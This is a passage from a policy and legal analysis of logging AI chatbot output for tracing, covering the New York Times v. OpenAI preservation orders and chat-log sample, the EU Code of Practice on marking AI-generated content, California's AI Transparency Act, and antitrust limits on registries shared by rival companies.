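OpenAI objected to the order publicly as well as in court. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and argued that it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. OpenAI also considered the demand speculative because, in its view, the publishers only hoped to find something useful. The publishers answered that OpenAI should have been saving the relevant logs since December 2023.

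The order also put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, since its rivals could still delete outputs. The software developer Simon Willison expected that some paying API customers might move to providers that were still able to honor their deletion promises.

With both sides' agreement, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI said in October 2025 that this left some data from April to September 2025, that a small legal and security team controlled it, and that the company had not given it to the publishers.

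The agreement also lists nearly 90 web domains chosen by the publishers. OpenAI searched for accounts associated with them and must keep preserving those accounts' output, wherever the users are. Most of the domains appear to belong to news sites, including the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. The publishers presumably suspect that such sites use ChatGPT to rewrite their articles. The original order covered everyone's deleted chats, but the continued monitoring covers only a few named groups, none of which is a party to the case.

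### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and the two sides argued for months about how many.

| Conversations | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | The publishers' demand in May 2025, by OpenAI's account |
| 120 million | A sample that the publishers requested instead |
| 20 million | A smaller sample that OpenAI proposed and Judge Wang ordered it to produce |
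| 88 million | Further conversations that Judge Wang ordered it to produce in March 2026 |

The 20 million conversations are a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excludes business, education and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it also excludes temporary and deleted chats, and that a strict confidentiality order governs its use. OpenAI had to remove details that could identify users.

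A random sample can include conversations from a large share of a service's users. If OpenAI drew the sample from 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 1,000 conversations in those two years would then have had about a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

OpenAI had proposed the figure of 20 million conversations but then refused to hand them over. It objected that each log was a complete conversation, so the publishers would see a great deal that had nothing to do with their articles (Brodkin, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order*). It offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

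She also pointed out that OpenAI had spent time and money removing personal details from all 20 million conversations, which made little sense if it had never meant to produce them all. She wrote that the company had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic or for some unexplained reason, and that neither "bode well for OpenAI."

OpenAI (2025) appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, also challenging a second order that gave the same sample to the book authors suing it. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reported that Judge Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026. He found that Judge Wang had properly balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

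Judge Stein's reasoning about privacy matters most for anyone who wants AI companies to keep logs. OpenAI had relied on a case in which investigators secretly recorded telephone calls. He thought ChatGPT's users had a weaker claim to privacy than the people in those calls, because they had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had found no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

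OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal was pending, but an AI tool had blacked out names and other details in 19 billion places. Judge Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand redactions per conversation and called the data unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

### The dispute over what OpenAI could search

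According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. These logs became central to a bitter argument over whether OpenAI had told the court the truth.

In May 2025 OpenAI's technical witness, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no way to search a large set of conversations for specific content and would have to build one at considerable cost. The company's lawyers made similar statements for months, and the court and both sides spent much of 2025 designing the sample of 20 million conversations on that basis.

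In a motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the court calls the Times and the other publishers, alleged that this was false. They rely on a second interview with Monaco under oath, in April 2026, which Judge Wang had ordered because Monaco was badly prepared for the first. By their account, OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023 and removed personal details from them. They say it used these conversations, with a smaller set of 10 million, to study how often its models repeated protected text, in a programme called Project Giraffe. They allege that the company had tools for searching such sets all along.

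The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and compressing tens of billions more, so that nobody could search them. They allege that, in the sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI replaced more than a million that it had deleted during the dispute and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They call this 10% of the sample, though their own figures come to nearer 9%. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, treat it as established that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a large scale, and tell the jury about the deletions.

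OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its formal answer on 14 August, it argued that the publishers had misdescribed events and built their case on routine practices in large lawsuits, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

Outsiders can't settle this from the public record, because redactions hide much of Monaco's testimony. The publishers' claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the preservation order looks overstated, since the agreement they signed in October 2025 refers to data tables that OpenAI had created in response to it. Users had also deleted some of the "destroyed" conversations themselves or chosen not to save them. But Judge Wang has criticised OpenAI's conduct too, finding that objections during Monaco's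 first interview had obstructed a fair examination.

OpenAI and the publishers had an earlier, similar dispute over OpenAI's training data. The company let the publishers' experts examine the data on special computers in one room in San Francisco. In November 2024 the publishers reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' search results. But OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had requested a change to a machine, that the change wiped a temporary drive the Times' experts were using wrongly, and that the experts only had to repeat their searches.

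On 2 November 2026, the publishers, who accuse OpenAI of copying 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide some or all of the main case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What the orders mean for a tracing log

OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations so that users could return to them, not to trace text. By the publishers' account, it gathered the Project Giraffe sets to measure how often its models copied protected work, so that it could reduce the copying. These records then became evidence in the copyright litigation. A log built to help teachers identify AI essays would be open to the same kind of legal demand, and a promise to use it only for that purpose would not bind a court.

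The publishers claim that ChatGPT's answers copy their work, so the answers are direct evidence, and the court gave them only a sample without names, under a confidentiality order. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone with a lawsuit can read anyone's chats. Someone who wanted one person's conversations for a divorce or a workplace dispute would have to make a different argument, though such requests are possible. In Ars Technica's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that police and private litigants could also seek users' data for as long as a company retains it.

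Other AI companies face similar demands. OpenAI complains that both the Times and Judge Wang pointed to Anthropic, which had agreed to produce five million user conversations in another case. OpenAI argues that a rival's choice sets no precedent, but Anthropic's agreement made OpenAI's refusal look less reasonable.

OpenAI repeatedly argued, as one of its main defences, that retrieving, cleaning and searching old conversations would be slow and expensive. A company with a tracing log would also lose this defence, because a service that could find a paraphrased essay among billions of answers could find copied newspaper articles too.

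A searchable log might protect some users, though. The preservation order covered everybody's deleted chats at least partly because OpenAI had told the court it couldn't pick out the relevant ones. If it had been able to, the judge could have ordered it to keep only the conversations containing the publishers' text and let it delete the rest.

These rulings seem to weaken two of the privacy measures that Krishna and colleagues' proposal and its supporters rely on. The first is a service that answers only yes or no. OpenAI proposed something close to this, in which it would run the search and hand over the matches, but the judge insisted on the conversations themselves, which is understandable because OpenAI was the defendant.

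The other is removing personal details. The 19 billion redactions showed how hard it is to do this thoroughly while keeping the text usable. Removing these details would probably also make a log less useful for tracing, because the best search method in the 2023 tests relies on rare words such as names. If the company removed the names from a stored essay about a little-known local politician, the search would lose some of the words most useful for finding it.

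### How much AI companies already keep

Supporters of text logs reply that companies already store most of this material, for example to detect abuse, so a log would add little risk. The retention periods OpenAI published in June 2025 allow a rough test of that argument. In October that year, the company confirmed that it was no longer under an order to keep new chats indefinitely.

| Service | How long OpenAI keeps conversations |
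|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team | As each user chooses; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As the customer's administrators choose; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; some features store data for longer if the customer chooses |
| API with zero data retention | Not stored |

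All of these periods have an exception for data that the law requires OpenAI to keep, and that exception applied in 2025. At a hearing in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers described the same 30-day period and said it covers even material already marked for deletion. Other companies set their own periods, so the argument may be stronger or weaker elsewhere.

The reply is largely correct for ordinary ChatGPT users who never delete anything. OpenAI already has their conversations, possibly going back to 2022, and Judge Stein's ruling allowed the publishers to see some of them. A tracing log would add little to the text a court could order the company to produce.

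But it would make that text easier to search. According to the publishers, OpenAI keeps recent conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. A thief or a court looking for one conversation would have to do much more work to search the compressed archive than to search an index designed to find any passage in seconds. A tracing log would need to keep years of conversations in such an index.

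The argument fails for deleted chats, temporary chats and most API traffic, which OpenAI normally discards within about a month. People took steps to keep many of these conversations private.

API customers have a further reason to object, because the conversations they send may belong to their own clients. A hospital or law firm that uses OpenAI's models in its software can ask for zero data retention. In June 2025, OpenAI could assure customers with zero data retention that the preservation order didn't affect them, because it had never stored their data. It couldn't have done so if it had kept a complete log for tracing.

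## The EU Code of Practice: logging made optional and limited

Under a December 2025 draft of an EU code, AI companies would have kept fingerprints or logs of their output wherever their other markings were inadequate. By June 2026, logging had become optional and subject to strict conditions.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI generated or altered it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

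The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, so six independent experts wrote a code of practice with help from the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary and gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply. National regulators called market surveillance authorities check compliance.

### From "where necessary" to optional

The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) required signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Where these had deficiencies, it required signatories to "establish and maintain" fingerprinting or logging to check whether their system had produced a piece of content. The draft suggested logs for text and perceptual hashes for pictures. Its glossary defined logging as verbatim recording and indexing, which for a chatbot means keeping the full text of its answers.

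"Where necessary" might have covered almost every chatbot, because plain text carries no metadata and rewording can damage a watermark. The draft mentioned an alternative, forensic detection, which looks for traces that an AI system leaves in its output even without deliberate marking. But the experts later judged forensic detectors too immature to meet the Act's requirements, so a company that relied on them instead of a log would have had a weak case for compliance.

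The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (March 2026) made logging optional. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* followed on 10 June 2026 and tightened the conditions.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies log? | Yes, where necessary | No | No |
| Reason for logging | Deficiencies in the other markings | Deficiencies in the other markings | "Where appropriate" |
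| Limits on the log | None | Output only, user control, deletion after use | The same, plus limited retention periods, access controls and immediate deletion |
| Is logging enough by itself? | Not addressed | Supplementary only | No |

### Who argued for the change

In the March draft, the chairs of the drafting groups explained that they had made parts of the December text voluntary because those parts went beyond the Act's obligations. They had received comments from hundreds of participants, as well as from governments and members of the European Parliament, but did not say who had objected to logging.

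Technology companies had pressed for flexibility from the start. In its 2025 press release *AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes*, the industry association CCIA Europe urged the drafters not to prescribe rigid technical solutions that might soon be obsolete. The press release did not mention logging.

Google made the legal argument in detail in its response to the March draft, complaining that the December draft had introduced requirements with no basis in the Act. Logging was already optional in the March draft, but Google thought the wording still implied that companies should use it to fix every deficiency in their markings. The Act requires only what the state of the art allows, so Google wanted the code to make clear that companies weren't expected to keep a log in such cases. The June text no longer mentions deficiencies, which fits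 Google's request but doesn't prove that its response caused the change.

Privacy groups had different concerns. WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026) criticised the December draft for not mentioning privacy, and warned that markings with persistent identifiers could help somebody profile or watch people. But WITNESS did not ask for optional logging, and it urged the chairs not to weaken the code in response to arguments based only on its legal scope. The final provision seems to combine the two positions, since logging is optional, as the industry's legal argument implied, and a company that chooses it must protect privacy.

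The limits may also matter outside the EU. WITNESS expects other countries to use the code as a model, including many with no equivalent of the GDPR, so a safeguard that looks unnecessary in Europe could be the only one in those countries.

### The conditions in Sub-measure 1.1.3

The final provision on logging is Sub-measure 1.1.3. It acknowledges trade-offs with privacy, security, cost and scale, and sets five main conditions.

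A company may use a log to supplement its markings or to make detection cheaper, but it still has to mark its output. This follows fairly directly from the Act, because a log leaves no mark in the content. For plain text, a watermark alone is enough, and the code requires no watermark for very short text (under 200 tokens). A log could be most useful for these short texts. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, longer queries improved the search up to about 50 tokens, so a log might recognise a chatbot's one-paragraph answer that is too short to watermark reliably.

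The log may contain only output, not users' questions, but answers often reveal what was asked. If a journalist asks a chatbot to summarise a leaked document, the logged summary may be enough to identify the source. The code therefore also requires companies to respect the protection of journalists' sources.

Leaving out the prompts makes the log less reliable. It rules out Krishna and colleagues' defence against students who request an essay a few sentences at a time, and it removes the evidence that a student asked only for a spelling check.

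Users must be able to read the company's logging policy and control what the company logs, how it stores the data, who has access and how long it keeps it. The code counts both businesses that use an AI system and individuals as users, but doesn't settle what happens if they disagree. For example, an employer might want to keep a chatbot's answers for a year, while an employee might want to delete one the same day.

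**The company must delete entries as soon as they have served their purpose.** This is straightforward for a log kept to investigate a particular kind of abuse. But a tracing log is kept for questions that nobody has asked yet, so its purpose has no natural end. The company has to choose a limited period, and any choice will suit some uses badly. Three months might be enough for a teacher but would be too short for most lawsuits.

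The provision does not commit companies to logging, monitoring or retaining prompts or users' interactions. It also doesn't stop them from keeping conversations for other reasons, as OpenAI does, if data protection law allows it.

### Whether such a log can serve as evidence

A person with something to hide has the strongest reason to use the delete button. The effect of deletion depends on whether the search finds a match.

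Suppose a court wants to know whether a company's chatbot wrote a threatening letter, and the other evidence puts the chance at 50%. A search of the chatbot's log finds 99% of its letters that are still there and wrongly matches 1% of letters from elsewhere. The table shows how the chance changes when some users who write such letters with the chatbot delete their log entries.

| Share of users who deleted the entry | Chance that the chatbot wrote the letter, after a match | After no match |
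|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% |
| Half | 98% | 34% |
| 90% | 91% | 48% |

Even if most people delete their entries, a match is still strong evidence, because deletion can't create a match. But a failed search becomes almost worthless. If 90% of people deleted their entries, a failed search would leave the court close to the 50% it started with.

The log can therefore help to show that the chatbot wrote something, but it can hardly clear the company. Krishna and colleagues had suggested that it could, but under the code an accuser could reply that the user had deleted the entry. Publishing a root hash at regular intervals, as Apple planned for its list of abuse pictures, would show that the log had changed, but not whether a user or the company had removed the entry.

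The company could keep a dated note of each deletion. If the note contained a hash of the deleted answer, anyone with access to the note could check whether a suspected text was the one the user had deleted, which would defeat much of the purpose of deleting it. Without a hash, the note would record only that something had been deleted and when. A court could order the company to stop deleting answers once a dispute began, but that would not recover those already deleted.

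Most people never delete their chats, so a log could still catch a careless student or show a newspaper that a viral story came from a chatbot, but it would be weak against anyone who had planned ahead.

The December draft would also have required companies to offer users a signed, downloadable certificate containing a chatbot's answer, which they could use to prove its origin to others. The March draft only encouraged this, and the June text omits it. The certificates would have let honest users prove they had used AI even if the company kept no copy of the answer, but they would not have helped identify people who wanted to hide their use of AI.

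### Who may use the detectors

The code goes into much more detail about detectors for watermarks and signed metadata. A company can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification from which anyone can build a detector. If the public may come across the content, they must have access to the detector free of charge.

Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who use a detector very heavily, if it is costly to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access.

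The main exception is plain text. Text watermarks are less reliable than image watermarks, so a company may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need until better methods become standard. Universities count as experts, so a university could check an essay, but the student who wrote it probably couldn't.

She could at least ask for proof of the result. The company must provide, on request, a signed record containing a hash of the checked text, the time of the check and an identifier for the detector. The record would show whether the university had checked the essay she handed in, but not whether the detector was right.

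Companies must also delete whatever people submit for checking as soon as the check is over. The March draft allowed them to keep fingerprints or logs of submitted content. The final code lets them keep a little data for security, such as traffic logs, but never an exact copy. It also encourages them to accept a value computed from the file instead of the file itself. These rules protect, for example, a newspaper checking a leaked photograph, but they also make it harder to spot an attacker testing altered pictures, so companies have to rely on limiting the number of requests.

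Google had asked for much looser rules on detectors. The comparison shows how many of its requests the June text met, though other participants may have asked for the same changes.

| Google's request in response to the March draft | Final code |
|---|---|
| Drop the duty to offer a free detector, or make it voluntary | Kept, with fees allowed for heavy use of smaller providers' detectors |
| Let companies withdraw detectors | Allowed if the replacement is at least as good |
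| Drop the rule that detectors must run locally or on servers in the EU | Dropped |
| Drop confidence scores | Dropped |
| Drop signed, downloadable results | Kept |
| Require only one layer of marking | Two layers for most content, one for plain text |

None of these access rules clearly covers a log. The code requires companies to provide detectors for markings, which it defines as something a company adds to the content. A company that keeps a log voluntarily must protect it and give users control over it, but it doesn't have to let a newspaper or university search it. It could limit searches to its own staff, as OpenAI did with Sora.

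### What happens when a provider closes

A company that stops offering its detector without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, must make the detector available to the market surveillance authorities so that they can still check older content. Without such access, watermarks that only a privately held detector can read would become useless once the company withdrew it.

The handover probably does not include a log. The code defines a detection mechanism as one that finds watermarks or verifies signed metadata, and searching stored answers does neither. The code could also be read as including logs, because it lets companies add other methods to their "detection solution" and mentions logging as a way to make detection cheaper. But the duty to delete logs suggests that they are excluded, and the company would need a legal basis for giving a public authority a large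 collection of its users' conversations.

OpenAI closed its Sora app in April 2026, before these rules applied. If a signatory closed a similar service today without replacing its detector, the authorities would receive the means to read its marks, but not necessarily anything like OpenAI's internal search, which didn't depend on marks.

### Connecting the detectors by February 2027

A free detector from every company is of limited use to a picture editor who doesn't know which company's system to suspect. She would have to try them all. The December draft expected companies that developed their own methods to work on shared detectors, or else to put information in the content about how to check it. The final code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors in at least one of four ways:

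- A common access method lets software send a query to the relevant detectors and understand the answers.
- A "signpost", which anyone can read, tells software which company's detector to use. It can be a second, open watermark, as in the system that Adobe and Digimarc demonstrated.
- A consortium of companies runs a shared detector.
- The companies find another solution that works comparably well.

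With a common access method or signposts, each company still holds its own detector. A consortium would be a new joint holder, and competition law would determine whether competitors may run one together. The code requires any such consortium to be open to all signatories, including small ones. GIFCT's board, by contrast, was able to keep TikTok out when two members abstained.

Someone who removes a company's watermark may also remove the signpost. According to the March draft, a public mark of this kind offers no guarantee of security. The signpost should still help with the many files that have lost their metadata through ordinary uploading.

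No option requires companies to connect their logs. A common access method could in principle also be used to search a log, but only if the companies agreed to it.

### What companies have done

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, just before the marking rules took effect, according to the European Commission (2026). By 18 November, 266 had signed. Only 103 had signed the part on marking and detection, since the other part concerns organisations that publish deepfakes and certain AI-written texts. The 103 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as Trufo, one of the few companies that offer a lookup service for Content Credentials.

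The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that signatories must accept each part of the code as a whole, so a company cannot commit to the free detector and leave out the rest of that part. Signatories can withdraw later. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. They have to show by other means that their methods are adequate, and can expect more questions from regulators.

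Anthropic watermarks text and restricts access to the detector, as the exception for plain text allows. OpenAI, whose public checking tool already covered images and audio, announced in October that it was extending this work to text in the EU. Restricting access reduces the harm caused when members of the public misread uncertain results, but it also means fewer people can measure how often the detector is wrong. The code doesn't require companies to publish their test results. WITNESS had asked for public summaries, but the final text only requires companies to give regulators documentation on request.

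Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's page on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies don't have to mark output that was already available before August, so a great deal of older AI content will never carry a watermark. A stored copy may be the only reliable way to trace a chatbot answer from 2024, but the code doesn't require companies to keep one.

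Systems that people run on their own computers are another gap. The December draft would have required developers who release a model's weights to build a watermark into them. The final code only encourages developers to add model-level watermarks. WITNESS had asked the drafters to keep the requirement, because individuals who use such models informally have no marking duty and people who spread disinformation would face no obstacle.

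### Detection as a condition of release

In 2023, before the code existed, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed making AI companies responsible for detection. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*, they argued that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting a model's output before releasing the model to the public, and provide a tool that anyone could use to check a piece of content. Dino Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's rules on marking and detection.

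The EU adopted a weaker version of this proposal. Signatories must test their markings and detectors before they put a system on the market, but they run the tests themselves and need no outside approval. Regulators can ask for the results and take action afterwards. The exception for plain text also provides less than a detection tool for everyone, even though text is probably where people find it hardest to recognise AI content.

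Approval before release would give a regulator more power to stop a company whose detector didn't work. But it would also require an agreed test, and the code acknowledges that recognised benchmarks do not yet exist. Until they do, a regulator would have to either approve almost everything or delay systems using its own improvised standard.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later postponed the law's start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking rules took effect. The act requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free public tool that detects these disclosures.

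| | EU code | California's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Binding law |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Who can use the detector | The public, with an exception for plain text | The public, with reasonable limits for security |
| What happens to submitted files | Deletion immediately after the check | Deletion once the provider no longer needs them to comply with the Act |
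| Log of AI output | Optional | Not required |

California's Act avoids the problem of unreliable text detectors by excluding text. It therefore doesn't help teachers check whether writing is AI-generated, whereas a European university can at least request access to a signatory's text detector.

The two sets of rules treat personal information similarly. California's tool must not reveal provenance data that could identify a user, but it must show data about the AI system. This is close to the distinction between personal and system provenance that WITNESS wanted in the EU code. The final code encourages companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of richer metadata, and to keep it separate if a user asks to include it.

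California also requires the hidden disclosure to include a unique identifier, the names of the company and the system, and the time of creation. The March draft of the EU code included an identifier too, but the June version requires metadata to state only whether AI generated or altered the content. An identifier doesn't oblige a company to keep a log, but if the company has recorded which account received each identifier, an investigator can trace a single picture to the account that made it. Such a record could be much smaller than a log of the pictures themselves and reveal more about the people who made them.

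## Competition law and databases shared by rivals

Competing AI companies that ran a detector together or pooled their output logs would jointly hold a database that each of them needed. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, even well-intentioned ones. The EU code requires a consortium detector to be open to all signatories, but it has no such rule for shared logs.

### How US courts judge agreements between rivals

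Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies acted together and that the arrangement harms competition.

The first part is usually easy to show for a shared database. The Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), a court filing that reviews the case law, explains that courts treat an association's rules for its members' businesses as an agreement. Competitors who exchange information with one another have also acted together. YouTube alone decides who may use Content ID, so that decision falls outside Section 1.

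Harm is more difficult to prove, and courts have three ways of assessing it.

| Approach | What happens in court | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned outright ("per se") | The agreement is illegal whatever its effects | Competitors fix prices |
| Shortened review | The harm is obvious, so the defendants must justify the agreement | Dentists in Indiana agreed not to send X-rays to insurers |
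| Full "rule of reason" | The plaintiff must show harm, and the court weighs it against the benefits | Companies agree on a voluntary product standard |

Companies that share a database will want the full analysis, which lets them point to benefits such as fewer scams or less abuse material.

### The Associated Press and its competitors

In the 1940s, the US government sued the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative news agency whose members published more than 1,200 newspapers. Each member supplied news from its own district, and the AP distributed it to the others. The by-laws barred members from selling that news to outsiders. A member that broke the rules risked a $1,000 fine or suspension, with no right of appeal.

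The by-laws also made it hard for a member's competitors to join. If the existing member in a city objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay a sum based on what members in its field had paid the AP since 1900. For a New York paper, that sum was more than $1 million.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), a Supreme Court majority held that the Associated Press's by-laws violated the Sherman Act. Justice Hugo Black's opinion rejected the AP's objection that the government was interfering with the freedom of the press. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* describes the case as a conflict between two ideas of a free press, one based on the rights of dominant newspapers and the other on those of readers and smaller papers.

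The remedy was narrow. The AP could continue to operate and restrict admission, but members could no longer set conditions for applicants that competed with them in the same city and field. The new by-laws also had to state that the effect on competition would not be considered in admission decisions. The Supreme Court saw no need for a broader order because the lower court kept control of the case and could step in if the AP found another way to discriminate.

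A shared database can therefore be selective, but its members should not decide whether their own competitors get in. GIFCT's board turned down TikTok through a procedure that looks uncomfortably close to the AP's, although no court has examined it. The effects of exclusion differ, since a newspaper outside the AP had less news to sell, while a platform outside GIFCT has to find more terrorist content by itself.

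### When a cooperative may expel a member

The AP's size helps explain why exclusion did so much damage. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a much smaller cooperative, a wholesale business owned by about 100 office supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest. Outsiders could buy from it at the same prices, but only members shared the profits. The cooperative expelled Pacific without a hearing or any way to challenge the decision. Pacific called this a group boycott, which courts had often condemned outright.

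The court disagreed. A cooperative needs rules to function, and expelling a member who breaks them does not necessarily harm competition. A court should condemn an expulsion outright only if the cooperative has market power, or if it alone controls something that companies need to compete. Otherwise the plaintiff has to prove harm to competition under the rule of reason. The court also held that the lack of a hearing did not in itself make the expulsion an antitrust violation.

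Under this test, the legal risk of turning away an AI developer depends on how much customers and platforms rely on the registry. If newsrooms only find it useful, a developer left out loses little. If music distributors refused every unregistered AI song, a small music generator shut out of the registry could not get its songs to market, and the exclusion would be much harder to defend. A registry could therefore be lawful when it opens and face legal trouble later as more companies rely on it, even if its admission rules stay the same.

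### The Trusted News Initiative

The Associated Press is again a defendant in a case about competitors handling news jointly. The Trusted News Initiative (TNI) is a partnership in which publishers and technology companies warn one another about content they consider false. Children's Health Defense, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. founded and formerly chaired, and several online publishers sued the AP, the BBC, Reuters and the Washington Post over the partnership.

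The plaintiffs allege that the TNI's members agreed to keep rival publishers off the main internet platforms. They cite claims that Covid-19 was manufactured and that masks did not prevent its spread. They argue that platforms suppressed or removed their accounts, and that they lost advertising, donations and readers as a result. They name Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter as participants in the complaint but have not sued them in this case.

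The defendants describe the TNI as a partnership for sharing information about harmful disinformation. They argue that, at most, they jointly decided what counted as misinformation and flagged some of it, and that the platforms then acted independently under their own policies. GIFCT defends its database in much the same way. The publishers also argue that antitrust law does not recognise the suppression of competition in the "marketplace of ideas" as an injury.

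The Justice Department rejected this last argument in July 2025. It argued that news organisations compete on the quality and variety of their coverage as well as on price, so an agreement that reduces variety can harm consumers. It took no position on whether the publishers had made such an agreement.

The department distinguished between arrangements by what participants agree to do with shared information. If ten publishers exchange warnings about a video and each decides for itself whether to report on it, a court would normally weigh the arrangement's harms and benefits. If the ten also agreed that none of them would carry the video, the court could use the shortened review, as happened in the Indiana dentists' case.

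Calling a scheme voluntary does not exempt it from competition law. The department cited *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), in which a nominally voluntary safety code was mandatory in practice. Hydrolevel made a safety device for boilers. An executive of a competing company helped run the committee that interpreted the code, and used that position to obtain a letter suggesting devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's salespeople then showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the engineering society liable. An AI company on a registry's technical committee would have a similar opportunity if the committee could declare a rival's records unreliable.

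Reason's *The Department of Justice Just Sided With RFK Jr. Group's Claim* (2025) criticized the filing, arguing that applying antitrust law to alleged boycotts by publishers harms free speech instead of protecting it. A government that can investigate why publishers reject a story gains influence over what they print. The law firm Perkins Coie warned that the department might investigate industry groups that check facts together and look harder at mergers involving companies that check facts on their own. In October 2026 the department was investigating whether the television networks that share White House coverage had broken antitrust law by halting it, according to Law360's *DOJ Investigating White House TV Pool For Halting Coverage*.

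The TNI case has moved slowly. The plaintiffs dropped an early version in May 2023, days after a judge in Texas transferred it to New York. They refiled that month, and the case reached the federal court in Washington, D.C., in September. In August 2025 the publishers told that court that the Justice Department had intervened too late and had not addressed whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a boycott, according to MLex's *Washington Post, BBC, AP, Reuters say US DOJ too late* (2025). Law360's case page, *Childrens Health Defense et al v. W P Co LLC et al* (2023), lists no ruling on the publishers' request to dismiss the suit, but its coverage is incomplete, so the case may have progressed since.

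Similar claims against advertisers have failed so far. X accused the World Federation of Advertisers and several companies of organising a boycott after Elon Musk bought the platform. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit in March 2026 because X had not shown that an antitrust violation harmed it, even if its revenue had fallen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). The video platform Rumble sued over the federation's shared standards for where advertisements should appear. The same judge dismissed that case mainly because Rumble had filed it in the wrong place, and did not rule on the merits, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*. Neither ruling established that shared standards are lawful.

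### The EU's rules on information exchange

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated behaviour whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement by proving that it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market.

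The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat current and future prices, production capacity, demand and business plans as especially sensitive information. Exchanging it can break competition law even without proof of any effect. Old or combined figures are usually safer to share, because competitors can't use them to predict what a particular company will do next.

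Competitors can coordinate through an intermediary as well as directly, so passing sensitive data through a third party does not make the exchange lawful. The guidelines do recommend having an independent trustee or a restricted team handle the raw data, so that participants see only what they need. They also note that a group sharing valuable information can harm the competitors it excludes.

The Commission is less likely to object to a technical standard if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to use the standard, and outsiders can get access on fair terms. A registry that met these conditions would face much less competition risk, though it would still need to protect its members' data.

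### Three risks for a shared registry of AI output

A log of AI outputs run jointly by rival companies could shut out other competitors, lead its members to suppress the same content, or reveal commercial data. Each risk needs a different safeguard.

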